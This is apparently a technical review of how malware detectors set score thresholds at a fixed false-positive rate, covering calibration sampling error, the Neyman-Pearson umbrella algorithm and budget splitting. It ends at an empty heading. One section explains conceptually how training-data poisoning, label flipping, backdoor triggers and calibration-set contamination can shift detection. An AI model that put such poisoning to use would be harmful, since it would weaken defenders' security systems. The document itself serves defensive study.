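# Malware Detection Thresholds at a Fixed False-Positive Rate, and How Poisoning Shifts Them

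## Scores, thresholds and false alarms in malware detection

Malware is software designed to do harm, for instance by stealing passwords or giving an intruder control of a machine. A malware detector examines files and raises an alarm on those it judges malicious. For decades detectors relied mainly on signatures, which are patterns that analysts drew from known malware, but signatures work poorly on new variants. Many detectors now also contain a machine-learning model trained on large numbers of labelled examples. The model gives each file a score, and files that score at or above a threshold chosen by the operator set off the alarm. Operators usually choose the threshold by deciding what share of benign files they are willing to flag by mistake, often one in a thousand or fewer, and accept the resulting detection rate. Both the model and the threshold depend on files that the vendor collects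 from outside sources. Anyone who can get altered or mislabelled files into that collection may be able to shift the threshold and change how much malware gets through.

### From file to verdict

He, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems*, divide the life of a learned detector into four stages: developers build a dataset of files, extract features (numbers that describe each file), train a model on the features and deploy it. Static analysis extracts features by reading the file without running it, while dynamic analysis runs the file and records its behaviour. Static analysis is faster and safer, and most systems use it.

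*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 3.2 million files. Its feature format turns a Windows program into a list of 2,568 numbers. Some record the file's size and how random its bytes look. Others record fields in its header, the presence of 76 telltale strings or string patterns, and details of its digital signature. Joyce and colleagues trained a LightGBM classifier on these lists. This kind of model adds up the outputs of several hundred small decision trees and typically reports the result as a score between 0 and 1.

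Thresholding uses the score only to rank files from least to most suspicious and to set a cutoff in that ranking. A score of 0.8 does not by itself mean that four in five files with that score are malicious. Scores from two models may also be on different scales, even if one model is a retrained version of the other.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Whatever the threshold, every file falls into one of four groups: malicious and flagged (a true positive), malicious and missed (a false negative), benign and flagged (a false positive), or benign and passed (a true negative). In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) published counts for each group from a detector of malicious Python packages. They ran it on about 92,000 packages uploaded over 37 days to PyPI, the main public repository for Python code. The counts cover 216 malicious and 91,608 benign packages.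 Each row of the table shows the same model at a different threshold, and the last column gives the average number of false positives per day.

| Highest FPR allowed | Malicious, flagged | Malicious, missed | Benign, flagged | Benign, passed | TPR | Precision | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 208 | 8 | 27,478 | 64,130 | 96.3% | 0.75% | 743 |
| 10% | 196 | 20 | 9,152 | 82,456 | 90.7% | 2.1% | 247 |
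| 1% | 180 | 36 | 781 | 90,827 | 83.3% | 18.7% | 21 |
| 0.1% | 92 | 124 | 81 | 91,527 | 42.6% | 53.2% | 2.2 |
| 0.05% | 77 | 139 | 35 | 91,573 | 35.6% | 68.8% | 0.9 |

The true-positive rate (TPR), or detection rate, is the share of malicious files that the detector flags. In the 0.1% row it is 92 out of 216, or 42.6%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign files that the detector flags, here 81 out of 91,608, or 0.09%. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, here 92 out of 173, or 53.2%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is nearly useless when so few of the files are malicious. In the 0.1% row the detector misses more than half of the malware, yet its accuracy is 99.78%, and a program that flagged nothing would have scored 99.76%.

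The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold, and each row of the table is one point on it. The curve runs from 0% on both axes, where the detector flags nothing, to 100% on both, where it flags everything. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores above a randomly chosen benign one, so random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The LightGBM classifier of Joyce and colleagues has an AUC above 0.99 on their test files and a TPR of 94.48% at 1% FPR. The second figure, called TPR at fixed FPR, is more useful to an operator because the AUC also counts thresholds that nobody would use.

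### Why benign files set the limit

TPR looks only at malicious files and FPR only at benign ones, so neither changes when the mix of the two changes, as long as the files within each class stay alike. Precision does change. If there are *r* benign files for every malicious one, then

precision = TPR / (TPR + *r* × FPR).

*Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, 2021) cites a ratio of about 80 benign files to each malicious one on a network. At that ratio, a detector with a 90% TPR catches an average of 0.9 malicious files in every 81 files. At a 1% FPR it also flags 0.8 benign files, so about 53% of its alarms are correct. At a 0.1% FPR and the same TPR, it flags 0.08 benign files, and precision rises to about 92%.

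The 80-to-1 figure applies only to singletons, files found on exactly one machine, and not to all files on a network. *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files* (Li, Roundy and colleagues) computed it from a study of program files on 100 million computers. Singletons made up 94% of the files, but the ratio among the rest could be quite different. The ratio also varies widely between settings. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) collects estimates that put malware at between 6% and 16% of Android apps, and cites work in which malicious files form the majority of download events. The PyPI packages above had 424 benign for each malicious one. A detector that judges every event on a quiet corporate network may see far more benign events than that for each malicious one.

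The next table gives the precision of a detector with a 90% TPR under three mixes: one malicious file in ten (as Kan and colleagues assume for Android), the singleton ratio, and one malicious event in 10,000.

| Benign per malicious | 1% FPR | 0.1% FPR | 0.01% FPR | 0.001% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 80 | 52.9% | 91.8% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| 9,999 | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47.4% | 90.0% |

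In the bottom row, a better detection rate barely improves precision. At 0.1% FPR, raising the TPR from 90% to 100% increases precision from 8.3% to 9.1%, whereas cutting the FPR tenfold while keeping the TPR at 90% increases it to 47%.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made this argument for systems that watch computer logs for signs of break-ins. He imagined a small installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. He stated that these frequencies were assumptions. A detector that caught all 20 records would still need an FPR of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. He also expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would learn to ignore the real ones too.

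*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from the leading security conferences and found that more than half relied, at least in part, on performance measures that did not suit the task. In its example, a detector with a seemingly excellent 99% TPR at 1% FPR raises 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones, because there are 100 benign files for each malicious one.

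Benign files also vary more than one might expect. Li and colleagues traced many of the harmless singletons, files found on only one machine, to ordinary software practices. Microsoft's .NET framework compiles programs separately on each machine, which produces executables that exist nowhere else, and some vendors embed a serial number or licence key in the program file. A detector therefore keeps receiving new benign files, and the few with unusually high scores limit how low the threshold can be set.

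### Budgets, and what they mean in alerts

The false-positive budget, written α, is the highest FPR that an operator will accept. It has no agreed value. Nguyen and colleagues report that production systems aim for 0.1% at most and preferably 0.001% or less, and that published research has used values from 0.1% down to 0.00002%. Joyce and colleagues also name rates below 0.1% as a common requirement.

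The number of false alarms a day equals the FPR times the number of benign files scanned that day. For the upper end of that volume, *Microsoft Malware Classification Challenge* (2018) reports anti-malware software on more than 600 million computers and tens of millions of items a day to analyse. Suppose ten million of those items are benign. An FPR of 0.1% then produces 10,000 false alarms a day, and an FPR of 0.001% produces 100. If one analyst handles 12 alerts an hour, the pace used in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), the first takes about 830 hours of work each day and the second a little over eight. Not every vendor has an analyst check every alarm. Without that check, the product blocks a legitimate program on a customer's machine, and the vendor relies on the customer to report the error.

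PyPI introduced a malware scanner as a pilot in 2020 and dropped it two years later because of the number of false positives. Montaruli and colleagues report that PyPI's maintainers told interviewers they could spare about 20 minutes a week. At roughly a minute per alert, false alarms would take about 15 minutes a week at the 0.1% setting and nearly two and a half hours at the 1% setting. A company that watches only the packages it uses can be far less strict. Montaruli and colleagues ran the same detector at its 10% setting on 1,596 packages from one multinational's list, none of them malicious, and got 46 false alarms in 37 days. The false-positive rate was therefore 2.9% rather than 10%, which shows that a nominal rate does not automatically carry over from one population of files to another.

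Lowering the allowed false-positive rate (FPR) reduces the share of malware detected, by an amount that depends heavily on the model. Using a dataset of 20 million files from the security company Sophos, Nguyen and colleagues set thresholds on one group of files and measured the results on another. An ensemble of neural networks caught 97.8% of the malware at a target FPR of 1%, 94.4% at 0.1% and 80.2% at 0.001%. On the same files, an ensemble of decision-tree models caught 80.6%, 52.6% and 9.9% at those targets.

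### Where the files and labels come from

Much of the data comes from public collections. The largest is VirusTotal, a website where anyone can have a file scanned by about 70 antivirus products. In *A Close Look at a Daily Dataset of Malware Samples*, Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti (2018) call it the field's de facto central collection point and put its intake at over two million unique submissions a day. They also list VirusShare, a large malware archive, and the Google Play app store. Security companies also collect data from their own customers. The singleton study, for example, used Norton's Community Watch, whose members agree to report data about the program files on their machines.

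Nobody can inspect millions of files by hand, so the labels mostly come from antivirus verdicts. Joyce and colleagues called a file malicious if at least five antivirus products without known ties to each other detected it, and benign if no product did in a scan at least 30 days after the file first appeared. They discarded the rest. Kan and colleagues set the malware threshold at four detections and excluded the remaining "grayware", about 9% of the apps in their source. A deployed detector has to classify uncertain files too, so Arp and colleagues warn against removing them from test data.

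The waiting period matters because verdicts change. Joyce and colleagues found 6,315 files that no product detected at first but that later met their standard for malware. All of them would have counted as benign if the same rule had been applied on the first day. Malware that stays undetected for longer than the waiting period is still counted as benign.

An outsider can influence this supply of training data in several ways. They can submit a file to a public collection or publish an app, and whoever next samples from that source may pick it up. Someone who controls a machine enrolled in a telemetry programme can affect the data the vendor receives. Outsiders can also influence labels, because a file's label depends on how other companies' products classify it. Vendors keep adding newly confirmed malware to their databases and retraining, as He and colleagues describe, so a file that a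 detector scores today may help to train its successor.

### What poisoning is

Training-data poisoning means altering or mislabelling the files used to train a model so that the trained model behaves differently. This can affect the score of every file the model later classifies. In an evasion attack, the model stays the same, and the attacker changes a malicious file until the model classifies it as benign.

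Label flipping, the simplest kind of poisoning, leaves the files unchanged but labels some malicious files "benign" or some benign files "malicious". In clean-label poisoning, the attacker crafts the files, but their labels are correct. In a backdoor attack, the model learns from poisoned files to associate a chosen pattern, the trigger, with benign files. Malware that contains the trigger then scores low, while the model treats other files much as before, so the attack is hard to notice in ordinary tests.

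He and colleagues assign poisoning to the dataset stage, the first of their four, because it enters there, even though its effects appear only when the detector is in use. The attacker may want the detector to miss malware or to raise so many false alarms that it becomes unusable.

Attackers can also target the threshold. Operators set it from the scores of a calibration set, which consists of benign files kept out of training. These files often come from the same collections as the training data and are labelled under the same rules. Files included by mistake or planted in the calibration set, a problem known as calibration-set contamination, can shift the threshold without changing the model.

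## How a threshold is computed from the scores of benign files

To set a threshold, an operator runs the trained model on a calibration set of *n* benign files and sorts the scores from highest to lowest. The threshold is the score at position *k*, where *k* is about α × *n*. With 10,000 files and a false-positive budget α of 0.1%, *k* is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-highest score. If no two scores are equal, the detector flags exactly ten of the calibration files. This threshold is the 99.9% quantile of the benign scores.

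Operators keep the calibration files out of training because a model tends to give benign files lower scores if it was trained on them. A threshold computed from training files would therefore be too low and would flag too many new benign files.

This step needs no malicious files, because the FPR is a share of benign files only. Developers need malware to train the model and to measure how much of it the threshold catches, but adding malware to this step would not improve the threshold. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, considers this a practical advantage because attackers change their methods quickly and new attacks are hard to collect and label, whereas benign data is plentiful and changes more slowly. Yao and Juarez (2026), in *FARE*, use the same calculation without any examples of the other class. FARE is a program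 that checks whether an image came from a particular certified image generator. An auditor cannot know which other generator a dishonest provider might substitute, so they compute the threshold entirely from 10,000 images that the certified generator produced.

A quantile threshold limits how many benign files the detector flags, but not which ones. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020) describes a commercial detector of malicious macros, small programs inside office documents. Through several versions of the model, the detector regularly flagged 58 harmless files, most of them from two financial tools that many businesses use. A threshold high enough to clear them would have passed almost every file as benign. A detector can therefore meet its FPR target and still be unacceptable to the customers whose files it blocks.

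### The most detection within a false-alarm limit

The reasoning behind this procedure comes from Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. They looked for the best way to decide between two hypotheses when one kind of error has a fixed limit. For a malware detector, the hypotheses are that a file is benign and that it is malicious, and the aim is to

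maximise TPR subject to FPR ≤ α.

Neyman and Pearson proved that, when the distributions of benign and malicious files are both known, the best rule flags a file if its likelihood ratio exceeds a cutoff. This ratio is the probability of the file's features among malicious files divided by their probability among benign files. The cutoff is the value that brings the FPR to α.

Nobody knows these distributions for real software, so the detector uses the model's score in place of the likelihood ratio. A threshold on the score works just as well if the score ranks files in the same order as the ratio would. If the ranking is worse, the detector misses malware that a better model would have caught at the same FPR, and changing the threshold cannot fix this. For a given model, lowering the threshold can only add to the files it flags, so the lowest threshold that keeps the FPR within the limit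 detects the most malware. This is why the operator counts all the way down to position *k*.

Most classifiers minimise the total share of wrong verdicts, which weights each kind of error by how common its class is, as Tong, Feng and Li (2016) explain in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. Training on equal numbers of benign and malicious files would give a false alarm and a missed piece of malware equal weight. Setting the threshold separately lets the operator decide how many false alarms to accept, whatever mix of files the developers trained on.

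### How much the rate varies by chance

The calibration files are only a sample. Another 10,000 benign files would have a slightly different tenth-highest score, and so a different realised FPR, which is the share of new benign files that the threshold flags. The size of this variation is easy to calculate under two assumptions. The calibration files and the new files must be independent draws from the same population, and the scores must be continuous, so that ties do not occur. The realised FPR at the *k*-th largest score then follows a Beta distribution:

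realised FPR ~ Beta(*k*, *n* + 1 − *k*).

This follows from replacing each calibration file's score with the share of all benign files that would score at least as high. These values range from near 0 for the most suspicious benign files to near 1 for the least suspicious. A randomly chosen benign file's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever model produced the scores. The realised FPR is the *k*-th smallest of *n* of these values, so it follows a Beta(*k*, *n* + 1 − *k*) distribution. Its mean is *k*/(*n* + 1), because *n* random points divide the interval from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 gaps that are equal on average.

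Yao and Juarez work this out for their 10,000 calibration images. At a target of 0.1%, where *k* is 10, the realised FPR has a 95% chance of lying between 0.048% and 0.171%. At a target of 0.5%, where *k* is 50, the range is 0.371% to 0.647%, which is much narrower relative to the target. The distribution depends only on *n* and *k*, so the same ranges apply to malware. For a vendor that scans ten million benign items a day, a 0.1% target means 10,000 false alarms, but the actual number could be 4,800 or 17,100, depending on which benign files were in the calibration set.

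The exact formula for estimating the FPR at a given rank matters much less than sampling error. Berlin points out that the obvious estimate, *k*/*n*, is slightly too high on average and replaces it with an approximation to the median of the distribution. With 50,000 benign files and a target of 0.1%, the replacement changes the estimate by about 0.6% of its value, while sampling error is about 28% in either direction.

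Tied scores are a more serious complication. If many benign files share one score, the detector must flag all of them or none, which may make it impossible to get close to the false-positive budget. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* describes a theoretical rule that avoids this by flagging files exactly at the cutoff with a fixed probability. That would be odd in a malware detector, since the same file could pass on one machine and trigger an alarm on another.

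Common malware models may produce tied scores. Berlin found that the scores of a boosted-tree model bunched together at around 0.1% FPR on a dataset of card transactions, and used logistic regression instead because its scores remained distinct at lower rates. The LightGBM classifier trained on EMBER2024 is the same general type of model as the one whose scores bunched together.

### How many benign files to collect

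Berlin also gives a rule for planning the size of a calibration set. At a fixed threshold with a true FPR of *p*, each of *n* benign files has a chance *p* of setting off an alarm. About 95% of the time, the measured FPR falls within 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of the true one. When *p* is small, 1 − *p* is close to 1 and drops out. If the error should be no more than a fraction *r* of the target, then 2√(*p*/*n*) = *rp*, which gives

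*n* ≈ 4/(*r*²*p*).

Under the rule, an FPR of 0.1% to within a quarter of its value (0.075% to 0.125%) requires 64,000 benign files. The requirement is 16,000 files to be within a half and 400,000 to be within a tenth. Each tenfold cut in the target FPR multiplies these numbers by ten, so an FPR of 0.001% to within a quarter requires 6.4 million benign files, twice the size of the EMBER2024 dataset including its malware.

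The product *n* × *p* is the expected number of benign files above the threshold. The rule therefore requires 64 benign files above the threshold for an error of a quarter and 400 for an error of a tenth, whatever the budget. At a budget of 0.001%, only ten files determine the threshold, even in a calibration set of a million.

The formula uses a normal approximation, which is less accurate when few files lie above the threshold. With 10,000 files and a target of 0.1%, it gives a range of 0.037% to 0.163%, while the exact Beta calculation gives 0.048% to 0.171%. The approximation is good enough for deciding how many files to collect, but it understates how high the FPR might be.

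### Choosing a rank that rarely exceeds the budget

Setting *k* to α × *n* gives an FPR close to the budget on average, so the realised FPR exceeds the budget nearly half the time. With 10,000 files and *k* = 10, the probability of exceeding it is about 46%. Tong and colleagues demonstrated the problem by simulating 1,000 datasets, each with 1,000 observations split about evenly between two overlapping bell curves. For each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold that kept the measured error at or below 5%. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error below 5%. Averaging the measured error over five subsets of the data (cross-validation) did no better.

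Their solution, which they call the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm, works with any model that produces scores. The operator chooses a tolerance δ, the highest acceptable probability that the realised FPR exceeds α. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside some benign files and train the model on the remaining benign files and the malware.
2. Score the files set aside and sort the scores.
3. For each rank *k*, calculate the probability that a threshold at the *k*-th largest score has an FPR above α.
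4. Use the lowest threshold for which this probability is at most δ.

The probability in step 3 follows from the Beta law. A threshold at the *k*-th largest score has an FPR above α exactly when fewer than *k* of the calibration files belong to the highest-scoring fraction α of all benign files. Each file belongs to that fraction with probability α, so

P(FPR > α) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over *i* from 0 to *k* − 1,

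where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* files out of *n*. Tong and colleagues count ranks from the lowest score upwards, which makes their formula look different but leads to the same threshold.

The algorithm needs a minimum number of calibration files. The most cautious threshold it can choose is the highest benign score, with *k* = 1, and the formula then reduces to (1 − α)ⁿ. This is the probability that none of the *n* files belongs to the top fraction α. If it is greater than δ, every lower threshold fails too. With α = 0.1% and δ = 5%, the condition is 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05. The left-hand side is 5.001% for 2,994 files and 4.996% for 2,995, so the minimum is 2,995. In general,

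*n* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α),

which is roughly 3/α when δ is 5%. A budget of 0.001% requires almost 300,000 benign files. The guarantee places no such requirement on the training data. As *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) explains, the amount of training data affects the quality of the scores, and so the detection rate, but not the control over false alarms.

With the minimum number of benign files, 2,995, the threshold is the highest benign score and the average FPR is 0.033%, a third of the 0.1% budget. The detector therefore misses malware that it could have caught within the budget. The next table compares the simple rule, *k* = α*n*, with the umbrella algorithm for the same budget and a tolerance of 5%.

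| Benign files | *k* under the simple rule | 95% range of its realised FPR | *k* under the umbrella algorithm | Its average FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.368% | none possible | – |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.048% to 0.171% | 5 | 0.050% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.081% to 0.121% | 84 | 0.084% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.094% to 0.106% | 948 | 0.095% |

With 10,000 benign files, the safer threshold's false-positive rate averages only half of the allowed rate. With a million, it averages 95% of the allowed rate, and the guarantee reduces detection very little.

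Setting benign files aside to compute the threshold leaves fewer for training. Tong and colleagues use half for each purpose. They suggest repeating the random split several times, training a model and setting a threshold each time, and letting the resulting classifiers vote. In their simulations, this reduced the other kind of error, which for malware means missed detections, and still kept false alarms under control, though their proof covers only a single split.

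The calculation can also start from *n* and *k* and give the lowest false-positive budget that the threshold can meet at a chosen confidence level. For 10,000 files and *k* = 10, Yao and Juarez put this upper bound on the false-positive rate at 0.157% with 95% confidence. Tong and colleagues plot such bounds against the corresponding ranges of detection rates. An operator without a fixed budget can use the plot to see how much a stricter limit would lower the detection rate.

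The algorithm is still in use. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to data arranged in multi-dimensional arrays, with α and δ both set to 10% by default. The guarantee covers only chance variation in which files are drawn for calibration. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes the files are drawn independently from an unchanging population, so it does not apply if new software differs from the calibration files or if some of the "benign" files are malware.

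### Keeping a fixed scale from one release to the next

Retraining can change the scale of the scores, so a carried-over threshold (one kept from the earlier model) can have a very different FPR on the new model. The alternative is a recomputed threshold, which is set using the new model's scores. Recomputing is simple enough for one threshold in one product, but it is harder when customers and other programs use their own rules based on particular scores, such as blocking a file above one score and sending it to an analyst above another.

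Berlin, who works at Cisco, proposes converting a model's raw scores to a fixed scale on which each value stands for a particular FPR. For every new release, a program scores a set of benign files, sorts the scores and estimates the FPR at each score from its rank. It then uses these estimates to convert the raw scores. A converted score of 0.5 always means an FPR of 0.1%, 0.7 means 0.01% and 0.85 means 0.001%. A customer who blocks at 0.5 can keep that setting indefinitely, even though the corresponding raw score changes with every release.

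Berlin tested the method on card fraud, not malware, using a public dataset of 284,807 European card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. Berlin trained a logistic regression model on 30% of the data, then used 59,706 legitimate transactions to build the scale and another 139,315 to check it.

| Converted score | Target FPR | Raw score | FPR on the held-out transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 0.0008 | 10.053% |
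| 0.30 | 1% | 0.0036 | 1.023% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.0207 | 0.1005% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% | 0.9993 | 0.0093% |

Translating raw scores is useful because it is hard to tell from a raw score how few legitimate transactions score that high. Only one in a thousand scores 0.02 or higher, for example. Reducing the FPR from 1% to 0.1% raises the raw threshold from 0.004 to 0.02, and the next tenfold reduction raises it almost to 1.

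The held-out rates are within 2.3% of the target for targets down to 0.1%, and within 7.2% at 0.01%. Some of this accuracy must be luck. About 60 calibration transactions lie above the 0.1% threshold, and Berlin's planning rule predicts errors of up to about 26% for that many, but the observed error was 0.5%. At the 0.01% setting, the detector flagged only 13 held-out transactions. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.0050% to 0.0160%, so the true rate could be half the target or well above it.

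The test also used only one model and one split of the data, so it shows that the scale can be accurate for a single release, but not how well a setting holds up as the model is retrained. The program extrapolates linearly from the scale's last two points for FPRs below the lowest that the calibration data can support. Berlin advises collecting more benign data rather than relying on this extrapolation. By the planning rule, estimating an FPR of 0.001% to within half its value would take 1.6 million benign transactions.

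### Budgets stated as numbers of alarms

According to *Transferable Cost-Aware Security Policy Implementation for Malware Detection Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), organisations typically fix the FPR at a level that lets human experts analyse every alert. If the experts can handle *B* false alarms per day and the detector scans *N* benign files in that time, the FPR budget is α = *B*/*N*.

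*ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision* (Drew, Zinar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector from the security company CrowdStrike for intruders who query a company's directory of users and computers to plan their next move. It classifies queries rather than files, but the threshold works the same way. The team defined three settings. The first allows an average of fewer than one false alarm per customer per day, the second allows fewer than 0.5, and the strictest minimises false alarms while catching at least 30% of malicious queries.

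| Setting | False alarms per customer per day | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.99 | 6.6% | 65% |
| Medium | 0.48 | 3.2% | 52% |
| High | 0.17 | 1% | 30% |

An FPR of 6.6% is tolerable here because an earlier filter removes common queries, and the figures imply that only about 15 benign queries per customer per day reach the model. The same rate would be disastrous for an antivirus product that scans millions of files.

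Drew and colleagues chose these thresholds on the same test data that produced the rates, so the rates are probably somewhat better than they would be on new data. A related experiment in the same paper gives a better idea of what to expect. The team trained five models, set each one's threshold on one part of the data to keep false alarms below one per customer per day, and measured the result on another part. The models averaged between 0.82 and 1.19 false alarms per customer per day, and three of the five exceeded the limit. This is roughly what one would expect when thresholds are set to just meet the limit, with no safety margin, although the two parts of the data also contained different queries.

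*Increasing the effectiveness of threat detection* (Abedlhussain and Lyapuntsova, 2026) applies a count budget to malware detection, allowing at most *K* false alarms among the benign training files. It counts them using out-of-fold scores, which come from splitting the training data into parts and scoring each part with a model trained on the others. Every benign file can then serve for both training and calibration, without being scored by a model that has already learned from it. The system blocks files that score above the threshold and sends a middle band of less certain files to a sandbox, an isolated machine where analysts can watch a program run.

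When Abedlhussain and Lyapuntsova trained their detector on malware from one collection, VxHeaven, and tested it on malware from VirusTotal, it automatically blocked 82.3% of the malware with no false alarms at a budget of *K* = 8. When they swapped the two collections, it blocked 96.7% with one false alarm at *K* = 2. The tests give only a rough estimate of the FPR, because each included only 119 benign files. A single false alarm changes the measured FPR by 0.84 percentage points, and the 95% confidence intervals extend up to 3.05% and 4.59%, respectively. They also appear to have limited the final settings to those with at most one false alarm on the test files, which would make the results look better than they should.

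A count of false alarms means little without the number of benign files scored. Eight false alarms are a rate of 0.1% among 8,000 benign files but 1% among 800. The Beta law also applies to counts, with *K* in place of *k*, but only approximately when the scores are out-of-fold, because those scores come from several models and the deployed model is usually a different one.

### Sharing one budget among several detectors

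Many products run several detectors and raise an alarm if any of them flags a file. If three detectors each have an FPR of 0.1%, their combined FPR can be as high as 0.3%. The simplest way to keep the combined FPR at or below α is to set each detector's threshold for an FPR of α/3. *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this with three signals that detect attempts to make a language model produce harmful content.

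The method relies on the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each of the three detectors flags at most α/3 of benign files, together they flag at most α, whether or not their errors are independent. The shares can be unequal, so an operator can give more of the false-positive budget to the detector whose detection rate it would raise most.

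The bound is loosest when all three detectors flag the same benign files, because the combined FPR is then only α/3 and two-thirds of the budget goes unused. If their false positives are independent, the combined FPR is close to the full budget, at 0.09997% for a budget of 0.1%. An operator can measure the combined FPR by running all the detectors on the same benign files and counting those that at least one of them flags. *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020) measures the false-positive rate of combinations of antivirus tools in this way. If the combined rate is below the budget, the operator can lower the individual thresholds until it reaches the budget, and then check the result on fresh benign files.

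Dividing the budget also increases the number of calibration files needed. With a total budget of 0.1% and three detectors, each threshold must have a false-positive rate of at most 0.033%. Under the umbrella algorithm with δ = 5%, this raises the minimum from 2,995 benign files to almost 9,000. Each of the three thresholds still has a 5% chance of exceeding its share. To limit the chance that any of them does to 5%, the operator must also divide δ by three, which raises the minimum to about 12,300 files, though all three detectors can use the same ones.

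## Why the false-positive rate in use differs from the target

The calculations above assume that new benign files come from the same population as the calibration files and that the model stays the same. Neither assumption holds for long in a working product. People install new software, vendors retrain their models, and many published detection rates use thresholds that no operator could have chosen in advance. These ordinary causes can at least double the FPR without any attacker, so an operator who suspects poisoning has to rule them out first.

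### Thresholds chosen on the test files

Researchers who want to report a detection rate at 0.1% FPR often draw the ROC curve for their test files and read off the TPR at that point. This uses the test files' labels to choose the threshold. A vendor cannot do the same because it does not yet know which future files will be benign, so it has to choose a threshold beforehand and accept whatever FPR results. Nguyen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that all the earlier malware detection studies they knew of had either made the mistake of choosing thresholds with test labels or not specified their method.

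Nguyen and colleagues measured the resulting error on two public datasets of Windows programs. EMBER2018 has 600,000 labelled training files and 200,000 test files, both split equally between benign and malicious files. All the test files first appeared after all the training files. SOREL-20M, the Sophos dataset of 20 million files, has 4.2 million test files and a separate validation set of 2.5 million for choosing thresholds. EMBER2018 has no validation set, so they created one by cross-validation on the training files.

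They then compared the TPR from thresholds chosen on the test files with the TPR from thresholds chosen on the validation files. The relative error exceeded 30% for some combinations of model and dataset, and it generally grew as the FPR fell. An error of 30% would make a TPR of 60% look like 78% or 42%.

The neural networks on SOREL-20M had the smallest errors, which Nguyen and colleagues attributed largely to the size of the dataset. To check this, they shrank the validation set by several orders of magnitude and left everything else unchanged. The errors grew, and the results no longer included the lowest FPRs because too few files remained to set a threshold for them.

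They concluded that a TPR at a fixed FPR is unlikely to be accurate if the number of test files multiplied by the FPR is below 100. Measuring a TPR at an FPR of 0.1% therefore takes at least 100,000 test files, and at 0.001% it takes at least ten million. Their own results at 0.001% don't meet this standard. At that target, the neural networks detected 80.2% of malware with 12 false alarms among 2.8 million benign test files, and the decision trees detected 9.9% with 11.

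### A score that penalises overshooting

Nguyen and colleagues proposed a score that combines the detection rate with a penalty for exceeding the target:

C = TPR − max(realised FPR − target, 0) / target.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware and has a realised FPR of 0.11%. If the target was 0.1%, the overshoot is a tenth of the target and C is 0.8. If the target was 0.01%, the overshoot is ten times the target and C is −9.1.

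The next table shows the results for thresholds set on validation files. The last two columns refer to the 0.1% target.

| Dataset and model | FPR at 1% target | FPR at 0.1% target | FPR at 0.01% target | TPR | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER2018, neural network on raw bytes | 1.18% | 0.081% | 0.008% | 50.0% | 0.50 |
| EMBER2018, LightGBM ensemble | 1.81% | 0.155% | 0.008% | 69.5% | 0.15 |
| SOREL-20M, neural network ensemble | 0.87% | 0.097% | 0.0089% | 94.4% | 0.94 |
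| SOREL-20M, LightGBM ensemble | 1.18% | 0.149% | 0.0043% | 52.6% | 0.03 |

A detector that flags nothing gets C = 0, and the LightGBM ensemble in the bottom row scores barely higher, even though it catches more than half the malware. Nguyen and colleagues found the same problem on EMBER2018. At a target FPR of 0.01%, a logistic regression model that flagged no files outscored versions that flagged a few and exceeded the limit. They regarded the model that flagged nothing as equivalent to having no antivirus installed. C suits an operator with a strict false-positive limit, but anyone who could tolerate an FPR of 0.149% would do better to look at the TPR and FPR separately.

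The overshoot in the bottom row is larger than it looks, because Nguyen and colleagues set each threshold for 0.9 times the target rate to leave a margin. The LightGBM ensemble's threshold was set for 0.09%, and the actual rate was 66% higher, so the ensemble flagged about 4,230 benign files instead of 2,550. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Even if only a tenth of the 2.5 million validation files were benign, about 225 of them would lie above the threshold, and the planning rule from the previous section would give an error of about 13%.

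A likelier explanation is that the files changed, since SOREL-20M separates its validation and test files by date. If so, the change affected the two models very differently. The neural networks exceeded their target FPR by less than 8% on the same files. At the 0.01% target, the LightGBM ensemble also erred in the opposite direction, with a realised FPR less than half the target. No single safety factor would have corrected all of these errors.

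Nguyen and colleagues had some success adjusting each file's score according to the ensemble's uncertainty. At the 0.1% target, one version of the adjustment lowered the LightGBM ensemble's FPR on SOREL-20M from 0.149% to 0.097% and raised its TPR slightly, to 53.4%. The same version raised the neural networks' FPR from 0.097% to 0.102%, just over the target.

### What later studies did

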